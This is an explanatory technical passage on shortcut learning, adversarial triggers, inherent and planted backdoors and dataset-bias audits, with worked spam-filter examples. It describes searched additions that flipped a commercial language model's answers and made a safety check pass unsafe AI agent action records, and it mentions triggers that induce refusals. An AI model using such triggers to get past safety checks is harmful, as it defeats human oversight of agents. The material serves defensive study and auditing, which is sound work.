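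If two answers differ, the operator has to decide whether rounding could explain it. GRIEF finds the first token that differs and compares the probabilities of the two candidates in a clean replay:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{token in the replay}) - \log p(\text{token in the suspicious run})$$

If the replay gives the two tokens probabilities of 50% and 48%, $\Delta$ is about 0.04, and rounding is a plausible explanation. If the probabilities are 90% and 1%, $\Delta$ is 4.5, and something has probably interfered with the request. GRIEF dismisses a difference if $\Delta$ is below a chosen limit and the original token is still among the most likely candidates.

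This rule avoids false alarms but can miss subtle attacks. In the mixture-of-experts experiment, the correct and incorrect answers started with probabilities of 25.9% and about 20%, which gives a $\Delta$ of only 0.26. An operator should therefore also check whether the probabilities shift repeatedly when the same requests run together. For mixture-of-experts models, Hayes and colleagues suggest running sensitive requests twice, with the batch in a different order each time. These comparisons could also reveal some architectural backdoors, in which someone has designed a model to mix users' requests.

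If an application combines questions in one prompt, the operator can test it by putting a harmless instruction in one question, such as to end with a certain word, and looking for that word in the other answers. To detect memory faults, the operator can compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy. Running prompts with known answers also helps, because it can expose damage to the code that uses the weights. The card's error counts are useful too, but Lin and colleagues found in the GPUThor tests that the count of repaired errors largely stops rising after a few thousand.

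Rare faults need a lot of tests. If a fault affects a share $p$ of requests, the chance of missing it in $N$ independent tests is

$$(1-p)^N$$

A fault that damages one request in 10,000 has a 37% chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests and a 5% chance in 30,000. Random tests may never produce the exact overlap that a fault requires, so varying the timing, cancellations and memory pressure matters more than repeating the same prompts. The operator should also repeat the tests after every update to the serving program and whenever someone turns on a new way of sharing the cache.

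## What shortcuts are and how an attacker uses them

Even when a server keeps every request separate, the model still makes mistakes, and an attacker can cause some of them. Many of these mistakes come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label but aren't part of the task.

### Why training produces shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the layout changed so that position no longer predicted the shape, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use where the shapes were and ignore what they looked like.

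Nothing in the training data could have corrected this, because a rule about position and a rule about shape give the same answers on these pictures. The training formula given at the start has no term for whether a rule makes sense, so training tends to settle on whichever rule is easier to learn. The network's design affects which one is easier. A convolutional network, which searches for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, couldn't have taken this shortcut.

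Networks that learn from real photographs make similar mistakes. Some fail to recognise a cow on a beach because the cows in their training pictures stood on grass. One model that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken a scan, for example from a metal token in the image, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. It did badly on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data.

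*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) traces shortcuts to two origins. Some correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing in front of water more often than other birds do. Others arise when someone collects the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. More careful collection can remove the signature, but a larger set of ordinary bird pictures will still show waterbirds on water. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. If the company wanted to classify habitats, the water would be the right feature to use.

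According to Steinmann and colleagues, a model may rely on the grass even when the cow is in the picture, because the shortcut may be easier to learn or the proper feature may vary more from picture to picture. A large model can also memorise the few examples that contradict the shortcut instead of learning the proper feature from them.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculate the effect for a linear network, which is much simpler than any real product. They divide the training data into clusters of similar examples, such as cows on grass and cows on beaches. Suppose the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin, and the examples scatter around every centre with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The trained network then gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

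$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the training data. If $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets 0.09. With almost no scatter, both would get nearly the same weight. The network also learns the directions of large clusters faster.

Earlier work mainly attributed shortcuts to the tendency of training to push classes as far apart as possible. Lim and colleagues found that networks can still prefer shortcuts when training limits this tendency. In their tests on real images, the network learned the shortcuts more readily than the proper features, even though the shortcuts predicted the labels less well.

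### Why an ordinary test misses them

Suppose that a certain footer appears in 4,000 of the messaging company's 5,000 legitimate messages and in 100 of its 5,000 spam messages. A filter that looked only at the footer would have an accuracy of

$$A(q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (1 - q)$$

where $q$ is the share of spam that carries the footer. In the collected mail, $q$ is 2% and the accuracy is 89%. The messages held back for testing come from the same collection, so $q$ is about 2% there as well, and the test also gives about 89%. A filter that read the content and got 89% right would look no better, although the footer wouldn't fool it.

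After release, spammers choose $q$. If they all add the footer, accuracy falls to 40% and every spam message gets through. A larger test set from the same source would only measure the 89% more precisely. Geirhos and colleagues point out that only data that differs systematically from the training data can show which rule the model has learned.

### When a shortcut becomes a weapon

A shortcut is useful to an attacker if the model relies on it, users can add it to an input at will, and adding it leaves the correct answer unchanged. The footer meets all three conditions. The hospital token fails the second, because an outsider can't easily get another hospital's token into a patient's scan. That shortcut can still harm patients even if nobody can exploit it.

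Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, give a similar definition, which in simplified form requires that for most inputs $x$

$$f(g(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \quad \text{and} \quad h(g(x)) = h(x)$$

Here $g$ is the attacker's change to the input, $f$ is the model and $h$ is a person's judgement. The model must also be accurate on ordinary inputs. People may notice the change, as long as it doesn't alter their answer. The definition leaves out whether users can make the change, which depends on the product.

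Researchers sometimes overlook the requirement that an attack leave the correct answer unchanged. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes attacks on a model that checks factual claims. Of the 18 most effective additions to the claims, 8 were negative words such as "nothing". One of these words reduced the model's score to 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also reversed the meaning of the claims, so the model's new answers may often have been right. When the search for additions also had to preserve the claims' meaning, the additions it found fooled the model less.

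Attackers can use shortcuts to harm other users in two ways. If a filter treats a feature as a sign of honest mail, a spammer can add it to a scam so that the scam reaches its recipients. This is easy because spammers write their own messages. If a filter treats a feature as a sign of spam, an attacker can use it to get honest content blocked, but must first get the feature into somebody else's content. On a shopping site, the attacker could put it in a review, and a filter that judges the whole page might then hide the seller's listing. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on similar attacks against language models, in which the attacker makes a safety filter reject harmless input.

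Honest content can also trigger a shortcut when nobody is attacking. According to *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), open models that reason before answering refuse some harmless requests because of particular words or formatting. Someone who knew those words could plant them in a document to try to make a model refuse other people's questions about it. Changing a filter's threshold leaves the shortcut in place and trades one harm for another, since a stricter filter lets less bad content through but blocks more honest content.

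### Openings in ordinary training data

#### Universal triggers

A *trigger* is a pattern that pushes a model to a particular output when someone adds it to an input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for triggers that work on almost any input. Their program searched for the text $t$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(f(t, x),\, y_{\text{target}})\big]$$

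This is the average penalty $\ell$ over many inputs $x$, where the penalty is small if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The search requires access to a model's weights, but anyone can use the finished trigger without that access.

Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews reduced one model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The effect was even larger on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that a model must label by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the implied pairs as contradictions. That word can change the meaning, so some of those labels may be correct. But words with no negative meaning, including a sporting term, also reduced accuracy on implied pairs to below 1%. The trigger words worked just as well on a third model that was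 not used to find them.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the triggers with the training data. They used a statistical test to rank words by how strongly they were associated with each label, and "nobody" ranked first for contradictions. They also took three words from the ranking without running a search, and each one reduced accuracy on implied pairs to between 1.45% and 3.77%. An attacker who has the training data may therefore not need the model.

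Pairs that really did contradict each other were much harder to attack, and accuracy on them fell by only 8 to 19 points on average. The researchers suspect that the models recognise implication by how many words the two sentences share. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for every pair.

Word associations explained much less on SQuAD, a collection of questions about paragraphs of text. Triggers built from strongly associated words worked only slightly better than inserting the attacker's answer alone. The models seemed to pick text that fitted the type of question. When the researchers shortened each question to "who?", "when?" or "where?", the main model chose the attacker's answer every time. A company that checks only which words go with which labels would miss this weakness.

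#### Backdoors that nobody planted

A *backdoor* is a link between a trigger and an output. Attackers usually create backdoors by tampering with the training data or the weights, but in 2024 Tao and colleagues found that ordinary training creates them too. They downloaded 40 image models and 14 language models from trusted public sources and searched each one for triggers no larger than those attackers plant. They found 315 of these "inherent" backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one standard image model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label for 93.82% of 50,000 test images. In a model that judges film reviews, one ordinary noun changed about 90% of the answers.

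The total includes some doubtful cases. One type of trigger mixes in half of a picture from another class. The researchers don't find it surprising that this changes the model's answer, and it might change a person's answer too. The main result probably doesn't depend on these cases, because small patches worked at least 75% of the time on all 20 models for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. For each of the 14 language models, a trigger of at most ten words worked more than 80% of the time.

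The researchers think the training data is the main cause. Triggers found on three CIFAR-10 models usually worked more than 70% of the time on models with other designs. But triggers from ResNet-50, an older design, rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer one. The ResNet-50 trigger consisted of random-looking pixels. The transformer's trigger resembled the class it made the model predict, and worked 72.4% of the time on ResNet-50. Some inherent backdoors therefore look like shortcuts from the data, while others seem to be specific to one family of models.

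An attacker needs a copy of the model and some sample inputs to find these triggers. Keeping the weights private makes the search harder, but a trigger found on a similar model may still work.

Defences against planted backdoors did badly here. On 16 of 20 models, one well-known detector missed at least 20% of inputs with patch triggers. Retraining worked better against these triggers. The researchers generated new triggers during training and taught the model to give the right answer anyway, which reduced the success rate of patch triggers from 95% to 27% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. The half-picture triggers still worked every time after retraining.

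#### Triggers made from statistics alone

Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (July 2026) extended the idea from words to pictures in *Statistical Adversaries*. They searched ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for visual patterns that strongly predict particular labels, and used statistical controls to remove chance correlations. Adding the remaining patterns to pictures changed models' predictions in the expected direction, and did so more selectively than general damage such as noise. The patterns also worked across different model designs, which supports the view that the weakness comes from the data.

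The effect seems weaker than that of the triggers Tao and colleagues found by searching a model. A wrong label moves up the model's ranking and appears more often, but it doesn't reliably come first. That may be enough to mislead a product that flags a picture when a forbidden category is among the top five labels, but it would matter less to a product that uses only the top label.

### Why a planted trigger can look like a natural feature

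If ordinary data contains triggers, a company that finds one can't conclude that someone planted it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can distinguish planted triggers from naturally occurring ones using the data alone, unless it makes assumptions about the data or the attack.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model towards "cat". Now suppose that nobody tampered with the collection and that photographers took many pictures of cats in hats. If the files are the same in both cases, a program that examines only the files must reach the same conclusion about tampering, so it will be wrong in one case. This matters in practice because real objects used as triggers get past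 defences designed for artificial patterns, as *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows.

In another example, Khaddaj and colleagues left the training data unchanged and added a small tennis ball to a picture, which made an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". This is weaker evidence, because the picture now contains a tennis ball and a person might reasonably name it. Adding deer antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other things is a better example. It makes models more likely to answer "deer", but most people would still recognise a horse with antlers as a horse.

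Every existing defence therefore depends on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each can fail:

| What the defence assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different from honest ones inside the network | The attacker designs them to blend in |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples reduce accuracy on honest ones | The attacker uses correctly labelled examples that do no such damage |
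| Features found in many honest examples are enough for good accuracy | The task also depends on rare features |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be how well the model does, on average, on examples with a certain feature when its training set contains $k$ others like them. The feature's strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

If one more example raises accuracy on such pictures from 40% to 44%, the feature's strength at that point is 4 percentage points. The method removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a variety of standard attacks.

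This assumption can fail too. Khaddaj and colleagues note that a few extra pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve accuracy on that breed, so a rare breed is also a strong feature. They answer that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger anyway, so there is no reason for a defence to remove the planted one instead. That makes sense for someone who wants to remove triggers, but a company that deletes its pictures of a rare breed gets a product that can't recognise that breed.

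The argument covers only what a program can learn from the examples themselves. A company may also know who supplied them. In the merchant's attack on the message filter, each message would look like normal spam, but a hundred messages from one account would stand out in the records. The company can also use what it knows about the task, such as the fact that a hat doesn't make an animal a cat.

Often the company doesn't need to know whether someone planted a trigger. If a hat changes the model's answer, the company has to fix the model either way, for example by adding training pictures that show hats on many animals. The trigger's origin matters when the company wants to block an attacker or look for other damage by the same person. A clean record of where the data came from doesn't show that the model is safe, because Tao and colleagues found working triggers in models where nobody had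 planted any.

### How the older results apply to current models

The triggers from 2019 attacked models much smaller than today's, and the original method has little effect on newer ones. Wu and colleagues tried it in November 2026 on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the average score across nine benchmarks rose by 0.4 points.

Short texts found by a newer search from the same group lowered the average score by 40.2 points. The search looks for a text that makes the model less likely to begin its answer with the word it would otherwise choose. The researchers picked one text per model before running any benchmark and added it unchanged to every question. Scores fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, so the failure of the older triggers is poor evidence that language models have become immune. But the search needs the model's word probabilities,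 and the models tested date from 2024 and are much smaller than the leading ones. The researchers also didn't trace the failures to shortcuts in the training data.

Commercial products can have the same weakness. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested Jev, a model that answers developers' questions about a text with probabilities instead of prose. Common tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, changed none of its correct answers in 10,240 tests. The study then used Jev's probabilities to search for one short addition for each of nine collections of documents. On new documents, these additions changed 114 of Jev's 264 correct answers (43%), while a neutral note changed none. The rate ranged from 10% to 67% across collections. None of the additions named the subject of the question, so they did not change what the correct answer was.

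Some additions also worked on other tasks. One that the researchers found on scientific papers changed 90 to 100% of the answers in five other collections, each with a different question. This was the most extreme case, and the average over all pairs of collections was 18%. An attacker could still find an addition on a task they can access and then use it against another company's product that uses the same model. In a separate test, one addition made Jev classify 9 of 30 unsafe records of AI agents' actions as safe, which would let harmful behaviour past a safety check.

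Telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted did not weaken the most common kind of addition. Hiding the probabilities from outsiders would probably make the search harder, but many developers need the probabilities to decide when to trust an answer. Jev's training data isn't public, so it is unclear whether shortcuts in the data cause the problem.

Language models still learn shortcuts from their training data. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that needs no retraining. A second model makes *counterfactual edits* to the input, small changes that add or remove the suspected shortcut but leave the correct answer unchanged. The product then takes a weighted average of its own model's predictions for these versions.

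Suppose a language model gives a message with the footer a 90% chance of being legitimate, and the same message without it a 20% chance. With equal weights, the average is 55% and the message gets through. If the version without the footer counts three times as much, the average is 37.5% and the filter blocks the message. Matton and colleagues prove that some set of weights gives the best possible prediction that ignores the shortcut. In general, nobody can calculate those weights from the trained model and unlabelled messages, because they depend on the training data, so their method uses tests to choose among several ways of averaging. It performed almost as well as models retrained on balanced data, but it works only if the company knows which feature to edit.

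## Finding shortcuts by comparing training inputs with their labels

The cheapest way to find possible shortcuts is to compare the training inputs with their labels and look for features that occur unusually often with one label. The company can do this before it pays for any training. An attacker who has the training data can do the same, as Wallace and colleagues showed when they picked trigger words from a ranking of how strongly each word was associated with a label.

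### One word in the message filter

Suppose the word "parcel" appears in 400 of the messaging company's 10,000 messages, and 300 of those 400 are spam. Half of all the messages are spam, so about 200 of the 400 would be spam if the word were unrelated to the label.

The simplest measure is the percentage of messages containing the word that are spam, which is 75% for "parcel". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used such percentages to look for "give-away" words, which let a model guess the label without doing the task. The measure is unreliable for rare words. If a word appears in only one message and that message is spam, it scores 100% and looks like a better clue than "parcel".

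*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares the share with the base rate, which is the share of spam in the whole collection:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{spam} \mid \text{word})}{p(\text{spam})} = \log_2 \frac{0.75}{0.5} \approx 0.585 \text{ bits}$$

A pointwise mutual information (PMI) of 0 means no connection between a word and spam, and 1 bit means that spam is twice as common among messages containing the word as in the whole collection. PMI ignores how often a word occurs, so the word that appears only once, in a spam message, gets 1 bit, the highest possible value here. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by adding 100 to every count before calculating PMI. Doing the same here would lower the PMI of "parcel" to 0.415 bits and that of the word that occurs once to 0.007 bits.

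Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-statistic, which takes the word's frequency into account:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} = \frac{0.75 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/400}} = 10$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of spam among the $n$ messages with the word, and $p_0$ is the base rate. The result, $z$, is the distance between the two in standard deviations. A word unconnected to the label rarely gets a $z$ above 3, but a company tests thousands of words. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000, so at a significance level of 1%, about 280 unconnected words would pass by chance. To prevent this, they divided the 1% by the number of words. This *Bonferroni correction* raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 5. In the message filter, a word in 400 messages would then need a spam share of 62.5% to pass, and a word in 2,500 messages would need only 55%. A word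 in fewer than 25 messages couldn't pass even if all of them were spam.

The base rate matters when the labels are unbalanced. If only 20% of the messages were spam, a word with a spam share of 30% in 400 messages would have a z of 5, even though most messages with the word would be honest. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) used the base rate to test a set of commonsense statements, about 22% of which were plausible. It ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times and flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

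The z-statistic relies on an approximation that is poor for small counts. *Fisher's exact test* instead computes an exact probability from four counts. For "parcel", these are 300 spam and 100 honest messages with the word, and 4,700 spam and 4,900 honest messages without it. If the word were unrelated to the label, the probability of finding at least 300 spam messages among the 400 that contain it would be below $10^{-24}$. For a word that occurs in eight messages, all of them spam, the exact probability is 0.0039, while the approximation gives 0.0023.

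The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and limits the expected proportion of false positives among the flagged words. *UNMASK* (2026) combines this method with Fisher's test, sets a minimum frequency and strength, and checks each flagged word on data not used in the search.

*Mutual information* measures how much it helps, on average over all messages, to know whether a message contains the word:

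$$I = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} \approx 0.0175 - 0.0100 - 0.0143 + 0.0146 \approx 0.008 \text{ bits}$$

The four terms correspond to the four counts, in the same order. Before anyone looks at a message, the uncertainty about its label is 1 bit, so checking for "parcel" removes less than 1% of that uncertainty.

The table compares "parcel" with the footer from the earlier example and with the word that occurs in eight messages. The last column gives the accuracy of a filter that uses only the feature in that row.

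| Feature | Messages with it | Share with the commoner label | PMI (bits) | Size of z | Mutual information (bits) | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footer | 4,100 | 97.6% honest | 0.96 | 61 | 0.54 | 89% |
| "Parcel" | 400 | 75% spam | 0.585 | 10 | 0.008 | 52% |
| Rare word | 8 | 100% spam | 1 | 2.8 | 0.0008 | 50.1% |

All these calculations treat the messages as independent, but spam often comes in campaigns. If 250 of the 300 spam messages with "parcel" are copies of one message, the evidence is much weaker than a z of 10 suggests. Deleting all but one copy leaves 51 spam and 100 honest messages, and the word then looks like a sign of honest mail. The company should remove copies before it computes anything, provided it also leaves them out of training.

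### Rare features that help an attacker

A company that ranked features by mutual information would probably never reach "parcel" in the list, because the word raises accuracy only from 50% to 52% on its own, and by even less once the filter has better clues. But this small average effect doesn't matter to attackers, because they choose which messages contain the word.

"Parcel" is three times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. If the filter multiplies the evidence from separate words, adding "parcel" to a message triples its estimated odds of being spam. A legitimate message rated 10% likely to be spam would rise to 25%, or to 75% with three equally strong words. Someone who can get those words into a rival's messages may get those messages blocked. A word three times as common in legitimate mail would help a spammer to the same extent.

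For security, the company should therefore rank features by share and z, then check which ones outsiders can insert. It should also keep a list of strong but rare features that fail the significance test, because a model may have learned their connection to the label even if the data can't rule out chance.

Common words that are only weakly connected to a label matter too. Gardner and colleagues found far more connected words in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, than a ranking by PMI would suggest. For pairs in which the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, "for" and "to" had the highest z-values. They then gave trained models single words as input and compared the 50 words with the highest z-values for each label with the 50 lowest. On SNLI, the average probability of the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than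 for the low-z words. On RTE, a similar but much smaller collection, the difference was only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so these figures may not show how much the words affect predictions in a full sentence.

### Models that see only part of the input

Single-word statistics miss clues such as a message's length or style. A *partial-input test* can catch more of them. The company removes a part of the input that the task requires, trains a new model on the rest, and measures its accuracy on examples held back from training. If the model does clearly better than always choosing the most common label, the remaining input contains clues that may be shortcuts.

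The best-known results come from language inference, the task in SNLI. The label depends on how two sentences relate, so the second sentence alone shouldn't be enough to predict it. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single words and word pairs from the second sentence. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied texts, it labeled about 53% correctly, compared with 35%.

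The clues came from how people wrote the sentences. Workers saw an image caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was false. To write a false sentence quickly, they often said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They also mentioned cats, probably because so many captions described dogs. To write a sentence that might be true, they often added a reason or purpose, which made it longer. Half of the sentences with at least 12 tokens were labeled as possibly true. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because the sample answers included "animals outdoors" and a puppy running "to catch a stick".

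Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten collections with a neural network. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label, scoring 69.0% on SNLI. On another of the six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model, which was given both sentences, had reached 80.6%. On the other four collections, it did no better than guessing. The largest gains were on the two collections for which people had written the second sentences themselves, but they found no general rule about which ways of collecting data are safe.

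Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models benefit from these clues by dividing the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which their partial-input model got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones.

Partial-input tests have found a similar problem in voice-spoofing detectors, security products meant to tell real speech from synthetic or replayed speech. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) found that in a standard dataset of such recordings, the length of the silence at the start correlated with the label. Models given only this length were up to 85% accurate. Removing the silence during training raised an established detector's equal error rate from 3.6% to 15.5%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the detector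 accepts fake recordings as often as it rejects real ones. Anyone making a fake recording can choose how much silence to put at the start, so this shortcut would be easy to exploit, though the experiment didn't include an attack.

Researchers still use such tests on newer data. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) predicts answers in language-model benchmarks from single words and word pairs. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tests a widely used fake-news collection with a model that sees only the metadata. The messaging company could train a filter on only the sending time and length of each message. If that filter caught most spam, the company should check how it collected its mail before trusting any other accuracy figure.

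### Utility and detectability

Many datasets record properties that are not part of the input, such as the hospital that took a scan or the mailbox that received a message. Mutual information can show whether these properties are associated with the label, but it can mislead when a property has many values. If each of the 10,000 messages has a unique serial number, the number identifies the message and therefore its label. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the maximum, even though the serial number can't help predict the labels of new messages.

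*Adjusted* mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the amount that random labels would produce:

$$\text{AMI}(A, Y) = \frac{I(A;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(A;Y)]}{\max\{H(A), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(A;Y)]}$$

Here $A$ is the property, $Y$ is the label, $H$ is the uncertainty about each, and $\mathbb{E}[I(A;Y)]$ is the average mutual information after shuffling the labels. For serial numbers, this average is also 1 bit, so the adjusted value is 0.

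Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, used this measure to rank the data fields in 19 collections of network traffic, including malware traffic. Internet addresses and port numbers ranked high in every task. Hiding them lowered accuracy on all six collections tested, including a drop from 39% to 29% on one ransomware collection. Hiding other suspicious fields sometimes raised accuracy slightly. Whether a field is a good clue also depends on who controls it. The name of the server that an app contacts can help identify an ordinary app, but malware authors can change it to avoid detection.

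A property can harm a model only if the model can recognise it in the input. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) therefore measure two things with a method they call G-AUDIT. *Utility* is how well the property predicts the label. They measure it as the mutual information between the two, adjusted for chance and rescaled so that 1 means the property determines the label. *Detectability* is how well a model can predict the property from the input. To measure it, they divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and use it to predict the property in the remaining part. They repeat this until every example has a prediction, then compute the mutual information between the predicted and real values.

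They applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 pictures of skin lesions that a model had to classify as malignant or benign:

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size were the most likely shortcuts. The researchers had resized all pictures to the same dimensions before the audit, so the model must have detected the original size from other traces. Year and size are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but did not help predict the label in this collection, so a model was unlikely to use it as a shortcut. A model could still work less well on some skin colours if it had seen too few examples of them.

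Even the highest utility, 0.052, looks small. To estimate the harm it could do, the researchers put an artificial, clearly visible mark on some training pictures, varied how closely it followed the label, and tested the models on pictures where the mark always pointed to the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the real properties, the model's AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random malignant picture higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a worst case, because a new camera would rarely reverse the connection for every patient. But an attacker who controlled the mark could, so a company whose users can change the feature shouldn't take comfort in a low average utility.

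#### Properties that only seem detectable

A model can sometimes predict a property that isn't visible in the picture. For example, if 90% of malignant pictures come from one clinic, a model that recognises malignant lesions can predict the clinic from the diagnosis. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by leaving the pictures unchanged and assigning each one a made-up value that partly followed the diagnosis. Models predicted this value well above chance, but the effect disappeared when the researchers measured detectability separately within each diagnosis.

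With this correction, the method detected real changes to the pictures in 32 of 36 trials. The four misses all involved mild image compression, which had almost no effect on the models that classified lesions. On a smaller collection of skin pictures, the source of the data caused the most concern and skin colour came second, so the zero for skin colour in the table is specific to the collection the table covers.

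Audits limited to race, sex and age can miss larger risks. Drenkow and colleagues also examined 5,201 excerpts from medical records, in which a model had to recognise stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than race or sex. But G-AUDIT can only assess properties that someone has recorded, and it can't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate clues, such as age, which is medically relevant to skin cancer.

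### Features that nobody has recorded

For pictures, a company may not know which properties to list. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to find them. The network, called a *variational autoencoder*, compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Training encourages each number to describe a separate property, such as brightness or position.

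The researchers then looked for numbers that differed strongly between labels. They measured the distance between each number's distributions under different labels, and its weight in a simple classifier. For each of the most predictive numbers, they took a picture, changed only that number in steps, and rebuilt the picture at each step. A person watched what changed and decided whether it belonged to the task.

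In a collection of lemon pictures, one of these numbers controlled the zoom. Bad lemons were mostly shown in close-up and good ones from farther away, so a model could grade lemons by their size in the picture. In chest X-rays, one number controlled the patient's position, which differed between people with and without COVID-19. The researchers also turned sound recordings into pictures, and the method again found the leading silence in the voice-spoofing data. In all six collections they tried, the shortcut was among the three most predictive numbers.

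The lemon shortcut was the only new one, which makes this result less impressive. The researchers knew what to look for in the other five collections, but a company examining its own data wouldn't. The numbers also don't always separate one property from another. In the X-rays, for example, the patient's position and the look of the lungs changed together. The method is also likely to miss small marks, because the pictures were only 128 pixels wide, and rare marks, because the network can rebuild most pictures well without learning them.

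One advantage of the method is that it can identify shortcuts that are hard to recognize from heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that a model uses. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the heatmaps highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, which didn't indicate that the shortcut was the person's gender.

### Where the comparison misleads

#### Connections that belong to the task

Gardner and colleagues assume that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, so they count any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and judges the whole sentence. They accept that a company that only wants to sort reviews can benefit from using the word.

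Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this treats very different connections between words and labels alike. Suppose 75% of restaurant reviews that mention pizza are positive because the reviewers like pizza. "Delicious" is also more common in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves a review's sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" can reverse it. Only the connection with pizza is likely to fail among people with other tastes. A word can also affect sentiment without any statistical connection to the label. If "wasn't" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, its z is 0, although adding it can reverse a sentence's meaning.

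Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify harmful shortcuts without knowing the task. That is right for ordinary use, but Gardner's strict assumption is more reasonable when there are attackers. In honest data, the word "invoice" is fair evidence that an email is honest, but a scammer can add it to a scam and the email is still a scam. The company should therefore be cautious about any word that outsiders can insert at will, even if the word's connection to the label makes sense.

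Large collections make the judgement harder, because z grows with the amount of data even if the connection stays equally strong. Gardner and colleagues model bias as people discarding some examples in which a word occurs with the "wrong" label. If they discard a proportion $r$ of these, the word's share of the other label becomes

$$\frac{1}{2 - r}$$

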